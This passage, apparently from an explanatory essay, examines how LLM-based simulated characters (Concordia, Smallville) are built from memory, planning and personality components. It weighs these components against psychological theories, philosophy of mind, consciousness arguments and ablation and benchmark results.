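This arrangement lets a psychologist compare theories by replacing either the way a character decides or one thing it knows, while keeping everything else the same. The comparison is cleaner than any that a brain injury allows. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest using the arrangement to diagnose failures. If a character keeps failing at negotiation, a researcher can swap its planning component or add one for social reasoning. They had earlier proposed that people could audit an agent's decisions by reading its components' saved texts.

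### Acting appropriately instead of maximising utility

In another of Concordia's first examples, four friends are snowed in at a pub, and two of them are arguing about a crashed car. The characters have components only for the three questions from March and Olsen that Greta's prompts followed. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues developed these questions into a general theory of human behaviour in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). They contrast this theory with those in which people maximise *utility*, a number for how much someone values an outcome.

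A utility maximiser lists the options, works out the possible outcomes of each, and picks the option with the highest expected value. Suppose Greta would earn £12 from selling Mr Doyle his clamp, there is a 90% chance he turns up, and keeping the shop open costs £8 in heat and light. Staying open is worth 0.9 × 12 − 8 = £2.80 and closing is worth £0, so she stays. If she would earn only £5, staying open would be worth −£3.50 and she would go home, unless the researcher also assigned a value to her reputation or to Mr Doyle's kitchen floor.

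Leibo and colleagues object to having to assign such values. The theory doesn't explain where they come from, so the researcher has to supply them, and small changes to them can reverse the result. March and Olsen's questions can be answered without them. Given a dependable shopkeeper and a customer in trouble, a language model predicts that the shopkeeper will stay open, because such people usually do in the text it learned from.

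Answering these questions is also a possible explanation of how people come to like things. Someone who remembers many happy evenings of 16th-century Mongolian folk music, and few of electronic dance music, will answer "What kind of person am I?" with "someone who likes folk music", and will pick it the next time she has to choose.

Leibo and colleagues model behaviour as if people asked themselves these questions, but don't claim that they literally do. They hold that a theory can be judged only by its usefulness. They think their approach and utility theories are both general enough to account for all the facts, and argue that theirs is simpler. If the prompt includes a goal of maximising some quantity, a capable enough model will output the action that maximises it, perhaps after some reasoning. A predictor can therefore imitate a maximiser without the theorist having to specify a utility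 function.

Whether this is simpler depends on what one counts. The calculation for Greta used three numbers, while a language model has billions. Leibo and colleagues reply that a utility theory would also need a large network to supply common sense. That seems right for a simulated person in a pub, but most economists' models work without such a network.

In the 2026 version of the theory, Leibo and colleagues treat rational calculation as a social norm. On this view, economists and managers calculate expected values partly because their colleagues would disapprove if they didn't. For contrast, they cite a study of Hadza bow makers in Tanzania, who make excellent hunting bows without knowing about some of the trade-offs in the design. Many of the bow makers explained their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way".

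The study shows that people can do something very well without working out the consequences. It is weaker evidence that they decide by considering what a person like them would do, because a habit learned by copying would look the same. Leibo and colleagues allow for this by saying that familiar decisions become automatic, but that makes it harder to say what evidence would count against the theory.

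### Giving a character a personality

The first version of Concordia turned traits into formative memories, as Matyas and colleagues later did with Big Five scores. A language model writes a life story based on the traits, facts such as age and gender, and a description of the setting. It then uses the story to write memories from different ages.

Suppose Greta's assistant, Tom, gets a high score for agreeableness and a low one for conscientiousness. The model might write that Tom, at seven, gave his lunch to a boy who had forgotten his, and then left his coat on the bus. Like any other memories, these can influence Tom only when a component retrieves them.

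*Designing Reliable Experiments with Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (García Navarro, Koneva and colleagues, 2024), a guide for social scientists, uses a similar method. Each character gets a goal and a random whole number from 1 to 10 for each of the Big Five traits. The demonstration has five users of an invented social network called ConnectNet, one of whom, Charlie, is there to spread misinformation. If Charlie misleads people, we learn little about the effect of his agreeableness score, because he would probably have done so with any score.

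Vezhnevets and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that they had not yet checked whether their characters showed the traits they were given. It isn't obvious how strongly the characters should show them. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that in people, the correlation between a broad trait and a particular behaviour rarely exceeds about 0.20, so the trait usually accounts for no more than about 4% of the variation in that behaviour. A character who was visibly conscientious in everything he did would therefore be less like a real person.

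A persona can also describe something narrower than a trait. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) used personas that combined an attitude to risk with an intention about what to do when a choice was risky. The persona was the only text that differed between agents, and it didn't mention the task, which was to forage for food among predators. The researchers tested eight personas, from risk-averse to risk-seeking, on 50 agents each, and estimated each agent's appetite for risk from its choices over 120 trials.

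An intention should predict behaviour better than a trait does, because it is much closer to the behaviour. For the same reason, giving an agent an intention is close to telling it what to do.

### How Tom gets to work

Those personas draw on the *theory of planned behaviour*, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen published in 1991. It is also Vezhnevets and colleagues' main example of a theory that Concordia could run. According to Ajzen, people act on their intentions, and three things shape an intention:

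- the person's attitude to the behaviour
- what they think other people would approve of
- how much control they think they have, or how easy the behaviour would be.

Vezhnevets and colleagues sketch a component for each of these, and another that lists the possible actions. Here is an invented case in which Tom decides how to get to the shop. The first component lists his options:

> It is Monday, 8.10 am. Tom starts work at the hardware shop at nine. The shop is three miles away.
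> What could Tom do to get to work?

The model answers: "He could cycle or take the bus." Next comes the attitude component:

> Tom enjoyed cycling by the river last summer.
> Tom finds the bus stuffy.
> Does Tom have a positive or negative feeling about cycling to work? About taking the bus?

"He likes the idea of cycling. He is slightly negative about the bus." The norms component draws on different notes:

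> Greta cycles to the shop most days.
> Tom's sister keeps telling him to get a bit of exercise.
> Does Tom believe most people approve or disapprove of cycling to work, and of taking the bus?

"The people he knows would approve of cycling. Nobody would mind if he took the bus." The control component is the last of the three:

> Tom's bicycle is in the hall. He checked the brakes last night.
> A bus leaves at 8.25 and reaches the shop at 8.45.
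> How easy or difficult would it be for Tom to cycle to work right now, and would he succeed? What about the bus?

"Both would be easy, and he would arrive before nine either way." The program joins the answers into one prompt and adds "What does Tom do?" The model outputs "Tom cycles to work."

Now suppose a researcher replaces "He checked the brakes last night" with "The brakes failed last night". The control component's answer should change to something like "Cycling would be dangerous until he mends the brakes. The bus is easy." The attitude and norms components should give the same answers as before, since Tom still likes cycling and Greta still approves of it. The model should now predict that Tom will take the bus.

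If the attitude component had also changed, and Tom had suddenly stopped liking cycling, the components would be less separate than the diagram suggests. Psychologists apply the same test to the boxes in their models.

Some changes are harder to judge. If Tom remembers falling off his bicycle in March, he may like cycling less and feel less able to do it. Both components could reasonably change, so the researcher has to decide in advance what the theory predicts.

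The sketch also doesn't specify how much weight each of the three should have. If Tom loves cycling but everyone he knows disapproves of it, the components supply both facts, and the language model resolves the conflict without a rule for weighing them.

### Simulators with needs, intentions and emotions

Yan, Piao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design*, supply such a rule. Their agents give each possible action a score:

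I(a) = w_att × Att(a) + w_norm × Norm(a) + w_ctrl × Ctrl(a)

Here a is the action, Att, Norm and Ctrl are its scores for attitude, social approval and feasibility, and each w is the weight of one score. The agent chooses the action with the highest total, I(a). With invented scores and weights, Tom's choice looks like this:

| | Attitude (weight 0.4) | Norms (weight 0.2) | Control (weight 0.4) | Total |
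|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle with working brakes | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| Cycle with broken brakes | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Take the bus | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.58 |

Tom cycles if the brakes work and takes the bus if they don't. But if the weights were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, cycling with broken brakes would score 0.71 and the bus 0.46, so Tom would cycle anyway because he enjoys it so much. Because the formula can produce obviously wrong results, it tests a theory better than giving a language model three sentences and relying on its common sense, although the model still supplies every score.

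The scoring is one of three parts in Yan and colleagues' design. Another decides what the agent wants, following Abraham Maslow's idea that people satisfy basic needs such as food before higher ones such as friendship. For a physical need like hunger, the program uses arithmetic:

new level = the smaller of (maximum level) and (old level + natural increase − amount satisfied)

If Tom's hunger is 60 out of 100, rises by 5 in an hour and falls by 40 when he eats a sandwich, the new level is 25. Safety and belonging depend more on how a person interprets events, so the language model estimates how much each event, such as a snub from a friend, changes them.

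The last part is learning, based on the theory that people learn from feedback and from watching others. This part stores the agent's experiences, its attitudes and what it has found out about different kinds of action. Before searching this memory, the agent writes a question about what it needs to know, so the search doesn't depend only on how similar a memory is to the present situation.

Yan and colleagues compared the complete agents with versions that lacked one part, using data that included the movements of 159 people in Beijing over seven days. They report that removing a part multiplied errors by 1.5 to 3.2. The parts are evidently useful, but the version without Maslow's needs had no account of motivation at all, so the comparison can't show that Maslow's account is better than another.

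Piao and Yan also led AgentSociety (2025), a large-scale simulation of society. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) cites it in a study of how emotions spread through crowds. Other builders start from other theories. The agents in *From Blueprint to Reality* (2026) have components for beliefs, desires and intentions, after the philosopher Michael Bratman. When they decide whether to adopt a new technology, their desires include mastering it and gaining their family's recognition. The framework in *Emotional Cognitive Modeling Framework with Desire-Driven Objective Optimization for LLM-empowered Agent* (2025) adds emotions, on the grounds that a single prompt leads to systematic mistakes in decisions that emotions influence.

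*Feeling First, Speaking Second* (Buscaroli and Tamburini, 2026) builds on *dual-process theory*, which distinguishes a fast, intuitive System 1 from a slow, deliberate System 2. One of its characters is Mario, a working man under police interrogation. When the officer speaks, separate language-model calls interpret the remark, update Mario's mood and his relationship with the officer, and check his goals. Another call writes a plan, perhaps to act confused. The next call, which represents System 1, writes his raw emotional reaction. The final call, which represents System 2, filters that reaction through the plan and his personality to produce what he says aloud.

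Buscaroli and Tamburini used a language model as the judge and found the inner monologue coherent and believable. In high-pressure scenes, however, planning could override the emotion. They conclude that emotion needs to come first in the cycle. Another possible cause is their choice of model, Qwen3 4B Thinking, which writes out reasoning before every answer. Even Mario's "unfiltered" reactions therefore came after some deliberation, which makes them a poor match for what the theory means by System 1.

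### The comparison with the brain

Leibo and colleagues also think Concordia's design resembles the brain. They compare the language model to the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, and the stored memories to the hippocampus. In their comparison, the components' current texts correspond to the *global workspace*, a proposed network of long-range connections that makes information available to many parts of the brain at once. Training the model on a character's own experiences would correspond to *consolidation*, in which a memory gradually stops depending on the hippocampus.

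If this comparison holds, deleting a memory before the model has been trained on it should stop the character from acting on it, but deleting it after training should make no difference. People with hippocampal damage, like Milner's patients, show a similar pattern, since they keep older memories that no longer depend on the hippocampus. But in a simulation where the model's weights never change, there is no consolidation, so half of the comparison doesn't apply.

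There is better evidence that the brain predicts language. Leibo and colleagues cite a study in which a language model's internal activity predicted most of the explainable variation in the brain's language areas. In another, people listening to a podcast showed signs of predicting each word before they heard it.

For behaviour more generally, Vezhnevets and colleagues rely on split-brain patients, who had surgery to disconnect the brain's hemispheres as a treatment for epilepsy. When an experimenter uses the left half of a patient's view to show them a reason to act, only the right hemisphere sees it, and the patient begins to act with the left hand. The left hemisphere, which controls speech, has seen something else. When asked why they are acting, patients confidently make up a reason that fits what the left hemisphere saw. The team take this as evidence that the brain completes patterns,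 producing whatever explanation best continues what it has in view.

This is striking evidence about how people explain themselves, but it doesn't support using components to explain actions, and may even count against it. The patient's words come after the action and don't cause it, whereas a Concordia character's action follows from words that came first.

### When the model already knows the answer

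Ajzen's theory correctly predicts Tom's switch to the bus, but the agent didn't need the theory to produce it. If a researcher put the note about the brakes into a single plain prompt, without any questions about attitudes, norms or control, a capable language model would still have Tom take the bus, because it has learned from its training data that people don't ride without brakes.

Theories stated in words generally have this problem. The prompt contains the phrase "perceived control", and the model supplies a meaning that fits a man with a broken bicycle. When a psychologist writes a theory as an equation, gaps in it cause errors or silly results, like Tom's ride with no brakes. A language model fills the gaps with something sensible, so the researcher may never notice them.

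The theory is probably in the model's training data as well. Vezhnevets and colleagues describe this problem with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. Language models are trained on so many papers about the game that their play is poor evidence of how people would behave. According to Vezhnevets and colleagues, many researchers disguise the game with a different story. Ajzen's theory is also widely published, and a component that asks about attitudes and norms in Ajzen's terms does little to disguise it. Vezhnevets and colleagues also warn that models may reproduce stereotypes of a group instead of its members' experience.

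The fact that an agent runs doesn't show that the theory behind it is right, because contradictory theories can run equally well on the same machinery. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Dual-process theorists say that System 1 produces the 10-cent answer and System 2 can correct it. Leibo and colleagues reject the two systems and attribute both answers to a single predictor, which sometimes stops early and sometimes writes out more steps. Buscaroli and Tamburini built an agent with two systems, and anyone could build a working one with a single predictor.

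The components also would not satisfy Cummins or Dennett, who wanted the parts to be less capable than the whole. In Tom's case, each component calls the same language model that makes the final decision, so the component that judges what his sister would think is as capable as Tom.

The third view can be defended against these objections, but that takes a more demanding experiment than building an agent and finding that it behaves sensibly. Vezhnevets and colleagues recommend comparing models with one another, varying the wording of prompts, and testing predictions on new data about real people. To test Ajzen's theory, researchers could compare the agent with one that uses the same language model and notes but no theory. They could also test a version that makes the same number of calls but replaces the theory's three questions with ones about Tom's horoscope, favourite colour and breakfast.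 If that version predicted real commuters' choices just as well, the accuracy of the original agent could not be credited to Ajzen's theory.

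## Fourth view: components are text given to one predictor

On the fourth view, a language model predicts text, a program chooses which text to give it, and words such as "memory" and "personality" add nothing to that description. The best argument for this comes from the way a language model works. Let x be the prompt that asks what Greta Holm does, and a the answer. Then

p(a | x, how the program produced x) = p(a | x)

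The weights are fixed and the model keeps nothing between calls, so the probabilities of its outputs depend only on the prompt, x, and not on how the program produced it. Greta is equally likely to keep the shop open whether two components wrote x, forty did, or a researcher typed it in.

Most people who argue for this view today defend only parts of it. In van Duijn and colleagues' summary, Murray Shanahan describes a language model as playing a role. The same model can play a character who claims to be conscious and another who denies it, so what a character says about itself is poor evidence about the model. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) argues on more practical grounds that, since most "teams" of agents are one model with several prompts, a single agent should be able to play all the parts in turn. Even Leibo and colleagues, who build characters from components,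 attribute both quick and deliberate thinking to a single predictor.

### Fodor's encapsulation and the prompt boundary

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor argued that some mental processes are *informationally encapsulated*, meaning they can't use what the rest of the mind knows. The usual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, because the process that judges their length can't use the knowledge that they are equal.

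In Tom's decision about cycling to work, the component for social norms gets notes about Greta and his sister but none about his brakes. This resembles encapsulation, except that every component calls the same network, whose weights hold a great deal of information about attitudes, plans and sisters. If Tom's sister keeps telling him to exercise, the model can infer that he probably doesn't much want to, even though his attitude is supposed to belong to another component. The same weakness appeared in Smallville, where Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *The Wealth of Nations*, which was written by the eighteenth-century economist of the same name.

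Planning isn't confined to the planning component either. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku writing rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented words that could end that line. When the researchers suppressed the planned word or replaced it with another, the model wrote a different line. A model that plans a rhyme without a planning component may also plan while summarising someone's character.

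Shared weights are a particular problem for components that check other components. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model that evaluates its own answers may rationalise an early error instead of correcting it. Greta's model assumed that Tom wanted to go home. A "critic" component that called the same model would probably accept the assumption too.

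Defenders of components can reply that the boundary does keep out facts about this particular agent. One of Park and colleagues' characters used her stored memories to describe Rajiv Patel as "an incredible person". The weights contain nothing about this Rajiv, so a component without those memories could only have guessed. A builder who wants more separation can also use a different network for each component, but the components would still share much of their general knowledge because language models learn from similar text.

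So a prompt boundary does almost the opposite of what Fodor described. The process that judges the lines can't use general knowledge, only the particular facts in front of it, while a component can use all the general knowledge in the weights but gets only some of the particular facts. But Fodor thought that only processes such as perception were encapsulated, and he expected reasoning and planning to draw on anything a person knows. By his standards, a planning component that uses general knowledge is quite lifelike, but there is less reason to draw it as a separate box.

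### Dennett's homunculi

Daniel Dennett accepted explanations of the mind that use little people in the head, as long as each had an easier job than the whole mind. Recognising a face, for instance, might break down into finding the eyes, measuring the distance between them and comparing it with stored distances. A theorist can keep dividing these jobs until each is simple enough for a machine to do, and then no little people are left to explain.

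Greta's components don't get simpler in this way, because each one, like Tom's, calls the full language model. The model that describes her character in two sentences could instead have done her accounts or translated the whole conversation into Portuguese.

But an explanation can be about how the parts are organised. We can explain a medication error in a hospital by finding out who told what to whom at the change of shift, even if every nurse is as intelligent as the hospital, if that comparison makes sense. In the same way, Greta's diagram explains why she would forget Mr Doyle if the second answer left him out.

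*Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents* (2026) added memory and self-reflection to an agent that switches between fast and slow ways of choosing actions, and tested the agent on simulated science tasks. Memory was of limited use while the agent was still carrying out invalid or outdated actions, and reflection did harm when nothing limited it. These findings concern where to put a component, and they don't depend on knowing how the model works inside. They only partly meet the aims of functional analysis, because they don't explain the thinking itself.

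Researchers can also continue Dennett's division inside the model. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that these models work partly by processing representations, internal states that stand in for something else. He gives four conditions that are together enough to make a state a representation: it carries information about the thing, the system can use that information, using it makes reliable behaviour possible, and the state helps cause the behaviour. A map of Toronto meets these conditions when someone navigates with it, but not when they use it to soak up spilled milk.

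One experiment that van Duijn and colleagues describe used a small network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Nobody had given it the rules or shown it a board, but researchers could read the position of every piece from its internal activity. When they edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. In another study, language models did arithmetic with many rules of thumb, each covering a narrow pattern of numbers. These rules seem simple enough to count as the kind of unintelligent parts that Dennett thought a mind should break down into.

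This answers his objection, but it doesn't show that the agent's components exist as parts inside the model. The parts researchers find there needn't match the labels on the boxes outside it, or even the labels researchers expect. The clearest representation of the Othello board, for example, distinguished "mine" from "yours" rather than black from white.

### Misleading names

The best-known complaint about names comes from McDermott (1976), who criticised programmers in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* for naming parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped the parts would have. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". He argued that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is, "until proven innocent", assuming what he ought to show. McDermott's advice was to call the loop "G0034" instead and see if the researcher could convince anyone that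 it implements some part of understanding. Melanie Mitchell quotes the passage in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021).

A common defence is that everyone in the field knows the words are shorthand, as Park and colleagues said of their characters "going to" places. Mitchell replies that shorthand can mislead the public and can also shape how experts think about their own systems without their noticing. *A Survey on the Memory Mechanism of Large Language Model based Agents* (2024) may be an example of the second effect. It argues in part that agents meant to behave like humans need memory because memory is important for humans. That follows only if "memory" means the same thing in both cases. The survey also gives practical reasons for agents to have memory that don't depend on the word.

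McDermott's advice needs some changes for language models. His "UNDERSTAND" loop would have run the same way if it had been named "G0034", and so would Greta's program code if its names were changed. But changing a heading in her prompts from "Greta's memories" to "G0034" may change the model's answers, because the model predicts from every word. It has learned from many stories how people treat their memories, so the label may help to produce the behaviour it describes. This is convenient for a builder, but it makes the behaviour weaker evidence that the component works like memory.

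Builders of older architectures disagreed about naming. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (2025) reviews programs that record their own reasoning. One of them, Soar, records which operators it applied. A developer may name an operator after something human, but the review calls such mappings "incidental". Other builders defend everyday terms such as "memory" and "attention" as specific enough to be meaningful and general enough to fit many kinds of program.

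A component can also deserve its name because of what it does. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that if someone reliably consults a notebook, the notebook functions as memory and is part of that person's mind. If they are right, a file of sentences about Greta could be her memory, provided it plays the right role in what she does.

### Could the right organisation make a mind?

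In *A Case for AI Consciousness*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) take this idea much further. They hold that a stored sentence counts as a belief or a desire because of how the program uses it. "Greta is eating supper" is a belief if the program consults it to find out what she is doing, and a desire if the program makes plans to bring it about. For their purposes, it doesn't matter whether one language model does all the processing or several share it.

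Their subject is *phenomenal consciousness*, which means having experiences, such as pain. They distinguish it from *access consciousness*, which means having information available for reasoning, speech and action. They rely on *global workspace theory*, which the psychologist Bernard Baars introduced in 1988. According to this theory, many specialised processes work in parallel and compete to put information into a shared workspace, which sends it back out to them. This would explain why someone who is shown a different picture in each eye sees one and then the other, but never both at once.

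The argument has four premises:

1. Whether a system is conscious depends on how it processes information.
2. Global workspace theory correctly describes the kind of processing that matters.
3. According to the theory, a system is conscious exactly when it has parallel processes that compete for entry to a workspace through a bottleneck, and the workspace keeps their information, makes it more coherent and sends it back to enough of them. Both the processes and the current contents of the workspace must influence the competition.
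4. A language agent could easily have all of this.

Smallville's characters don't qualify, because everything they perceive, believe or plan goes into one memory stream without having to compete for entry. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would leave the language model unchanged but divide the stream between three components, one for perceptions, one for beliefs, and one for desires and plans. From time to time, a function would choose the ten most noticeable perceptions and the 40 beliefs, desires and plans that score highest for importance, relevance and recency. Only these could enter the workspace, where the agent would make its plans and choose its actions. The results would go back to the component for beliefs and the one for desires and plans.

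Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reached the third premise partly by thought experiment. To reject other researchers' requirement that the workspace be small, they imagine a person whose working memory grows from seven items to ten thousand. Surely, they argue, she would be conscious of more, not unconscious. They drop several other requirements in the same way. This is persuasive for each requirement taken separately, but a system that lacked all of them might still fail to be conscious.

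They discuss two objections. The first is that a network of about five neurons could come close to meeting the conditions, with two for sensing, one to control entry to the workspace, one for processing and one to move a limb. Few people would call such a network conscious. The second is that the theory explains which information is conscious in a person, whom we already know to be conscious, but may not tell us which systems are conscious.

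Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini sympathise with both objections, but they ask critics to say what is missing. If it is the ability to think or to act as an agent, they believe language agents have it and five neurons don't. This won't persuade anyone who holds the fourth view, because whether the agent thinks is the point in dispute.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth would reject the first premise. As van Duijn and colleagues explain, Seth ties consciousness to the regulation of a body that has to keep itself alive. If he is right, rearranging prompts could never produce consciousness.

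### A workspace inside the model

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found something like a workspace without adding any components. For each token, they calculated which pattern of internal activity makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later, on average over a thousand texts. Only a few of these patterns are strongly active at a time, and they often stand for concepts the model is using but hasn't written. For instance, the pattern for "halfway" was active when Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five. With these patterns suppressed, a model still wrote fluently but had trouble with complex reasoning.

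Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. They point out that the model has no obviously separate, encapsulated processes competing for the workspace, and that information passes through its layers once instead of circulating as it does in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache, who both helped develop the brain version of the theory, agree in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026) that there are close similarities to the human workspace. They propose further tests based on experiments with people.

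The discovery complicates both positions. If the model already has much of the organisation that global workspace theory requires, then an agent doesn't get that organisation from the components around the model. But a predictor that contains a workspace is also more interesting than the phrase "just one predictor" suggests.

### The one-prompt test

A researcher could run Greta's three calls, save all the text, and put it into one long prompt in the original order: the notes about Greta, the first question and its answer, the day's events, the second question and its answer, and finally the question of what Greta does. Both versions contain the same text, but only the long prompt includes the notes and events when the model predicts her decision. The researcher would repeat this many times, with many characters, and compare the decisions from the two versions.

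The researcher should paste in the saved answers rather than ask the model to write them all in one response. *Prompt Chaining or Stepwise Prompt* (2024) compared separate calls for drafting, criticising and improving a summary with a single prompt that asked for all three. With GPT-3.5, the single prompt produced better criticisms, scoring 52 against 25, but the separate calls produced better final summaries. The paper suggests that the single prompt may have led to "a simulated refinement process". A model that must criticise its own draft in the same response might write a draft with faults that are easy to criticise.

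The software should also process the long prompt from scratch. A model computes numbers for each token that depend on the preceding text, and programs often save these numbers to avoid recomputing them. *Accelerating Language Model Workflows with Prompt Choreography* (2025) notes that reusing them in a new arrangement can change how the model represents a message. The numbers saved for Greta's description could still reflect notes that the new prompt is supposed to leave out.

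*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* contains the nearest existing experiment. The paper first proves that one agent playing every part produces the same results as separate agents, if each step has the same visible text and any randomness is shared. Under these conditions, the first step draws on the same probabilities in both versions and so produces the same text. The next step then sees the same text in both versions, so its output also matches, and so on for every later step.

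In the experiments, though, the single agent also kept the earlier parts of the conversation, so it did not receive exactly the same text as the separate calls. With GPT-4o mini and one set of prompt chains, the score on a coding test was 90.1% with separate calls and 91.1% in one conversation. On questions that require combining several facts, the score fell from 72.1 with separate calls to 68.4 in one conversation. A second set of chains scored 73.5 on those questions in both setups. The boundaries evidently matter sometimes, but these tasks had right answers and involved no simulated people.

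For simulated people, the four views predict different things:

| View | Prediction for the long prompt |
|---|---|
| Components keep a character consistent | No real difference for Greta, but worse decisions for a character with thousands of notes, most of them irrelevant |
| The agent is a cognitive architecture | Different mistakes, because separate calls lose facts at the boundaries, and do so in the same places with another language model |
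| Components are psychological theories | Less human decisions, if the theory correctly says that the processes are separate |
| Components are text | Any difference disappears if the last separate call gets the same text as the long prompt |

The last prediction is bound to come true, since it follows from the equation for Greta's answer. No result could refute the fourth view, but some would make it much less useful. Suppose the second answer leaves out Mr Doyle, so Greta shuts the shop when the calls are separate but stays when she can see in the long prompt that he telephoned. If this happened with every language model, we could predict her mistake from a diagram of the boundaries but not from the claim that "it's all text". If the decisions hardly ever differed, even for characters with long histories, there would be little reason to draw the boxes.

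## What each component adds, and whether stronger models still need it

If a component matters, removing it should change what the agent does. Programmers call this experiment an *ablation*. It is easier to run on an agent than on a person, because a programmer can remove a memory component by deleting a few lines of code, while psychologists have to rely on cases of brain injury. Choosing the comparison is harder, because a memory component may do better than no memory and still do worse than pasting the whole history into the prompt or letting the agent search a text file.

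### What the Smallville interviews measured

Park and colleagues ran the best-known ablation in 2023, using GPT-3.5. After two game days, they interviewed their characters with 25 questions about self-knowledge ("Give an introduction of yourself"), memory ("Who is running for mayor?"), plans, reactions to events such as a burning breakfast, and reflections, such as whom the character would most like to spend time with.

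Each of the 100 raters first watched a replay of one character's life. For one question of each type, the rater ranked five answers from most to least believable. Four came from the model, with different amounts of stored text available to it. The fifth came from an online worker whom the researchers had paid to watch the same replay and answer in character. TrueSkill, a rating system that Xbox Live uses to rank players, turned the rankings into scores:

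| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Complete design | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Paid human writers | 22.95 |
| No memory, plans or reflections | 21.21 |

Under TrueSkill's standard settings, the rating gaps imply that the complete design would beat the version without observations, plans or reflections about 93% of the time. A character with only observations would beat one with none of the three 77% of the time. A character with observations and plans would beat one with only observations just 58% of the time, and the complete design, which adds reflections, would beat the one with observations and plans 69% of the time.

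Park and colleagues described the difference between the top and bottom versions as eight standard deviations, which would be a very large effect in psychology. An effect size is normally the difference between two averages divided by how much individual people or answers vary. Park and colleagues instead divided by TrueSkill's sigma, about 0.7 here, which measures how uncertain a rating is. More raters would have shrunk sigma and increased the reported effect, even if the characters' answers had stayed the same.

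The researchers also removed the components cumulatively. They never removed only plans or only observations, so we don't know what either contributes when the other components are present. Reflections already condense many observations, so a character with only reflections might have done quite well.

Without reflections, Maria Lopez didn't know what to buy Wolfgang for his birthday, although they had talked many times. With them, she suggested something related to mathematical music composition, which is a real improvement. But the questions also suited the components, since a character who can read tomorrow's schedule has an advantage when asked about it.

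The human writers' answers did not differ significantly from those of the barest version, and Park and colleagues replaced four of the 25 sets because they were so poor. They meant the human answers as a check on basic competence, so the result doesn't show that the characters were more believable than people.

### Every combination of five components

Removing parts in one fixed order credits each part with whatever it happened to add at that point. The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, averages over every order. Suppose someone builds an agent by adding its components in random order. The Shapley value of planning is the average change in the score at the moment planning goes in:

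φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of components, S is any set of them that lacks component i, |S| is the size of that set, and v is the score. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the components in S come before i.

The calculation requires a score for each of the 32 agents that can be made by including or leaving out each of the five components. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) measured these scores using a model with eight billion weights. It tested the agents on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several sources, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

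| Component | Value on HotpotQA | Value on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

Tools accounted for most of the improvement, and planning made the agent worse on average. The individual GSM8K scores show how much a component's value depends on which others the agent has. An agent with tools and reflection solved 33% of the problems, and adding memory raised this to 38%. But an agent with tools, reflection and reasoning solved 43%, and adding memory lowered this to 42%. Also adding planning lowered it to 24%, barely better than the 22% for tools alone.

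These GSM8K scores come from only 100 problems, so the small differences could be due to chance, though the drop from 42% to 24% is unlikely to be. All of the scores are also low, which is a bigger concern. Models of this size have scored far higher on GSM8K when simply asked to work step by step. Some of these components may be fixing problems that the other components' prompts created.

### Memory compared with keeping everything

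The usual tests of memory components are LoCoMo and LongMemEval. LoCoMo has ten long conversations, each spread over many sessions, and 1,986 questions about them. LongMemEval has 500 questions, and its commonly used version has about 115,000 tokens of chat history. *Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 52 memory systems and found that these two tests made up 62% of all the testing the systems' builders had reported.

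Published scores are hard to compare because, as *Eywa* (2026) points out, each team uses its own models and prompts to extract memories, answer questions and grade the answers. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by testing 11 designs while keeping the rest of the agent the same. The table shows three of them. One searches for keywords, one puts the full history in the prompt, and one has a language model build a graph of the people and things mentioned and the relations between them. Each number is a grade from 0 to 1 assigned by another language model.

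| Test and model | Keyword search | Full history | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, Qwen3-8B | 0.470 | 0.589 | 0.648 |
| LoCoMo, Qwen3-32B | 0.487 | 0.669 | 0.683 |
| LoCoMo, Gemma 4 26B | 0.555 | 0.688 | 0.719 |
| LongMemEval, Qwen3-8B | 0.480 | 0.120 | 0.537 |
| LongMemEval, Qwen3-32B | 0.497 | 0.190 | 0.627 |
| LongMemEval, Gemma 4 26B | 0.513 | 0.110 | 0.667 |

On LoCoMo, whose conversations fit in all these models' prompts, the graph beat the full history by between one and six points, and the full history beat every other design. *MemMachine* (2026) argues that memory systems do better than the full history even when the history fits, because models overlook material in the middle of a long prompt. Huang and colleagues' results support this only for the graph. On LongMemEval, the graph's test run took about 16 hours, mostly to build the graph, while the simple searches usually finished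 in under an hour and a half.

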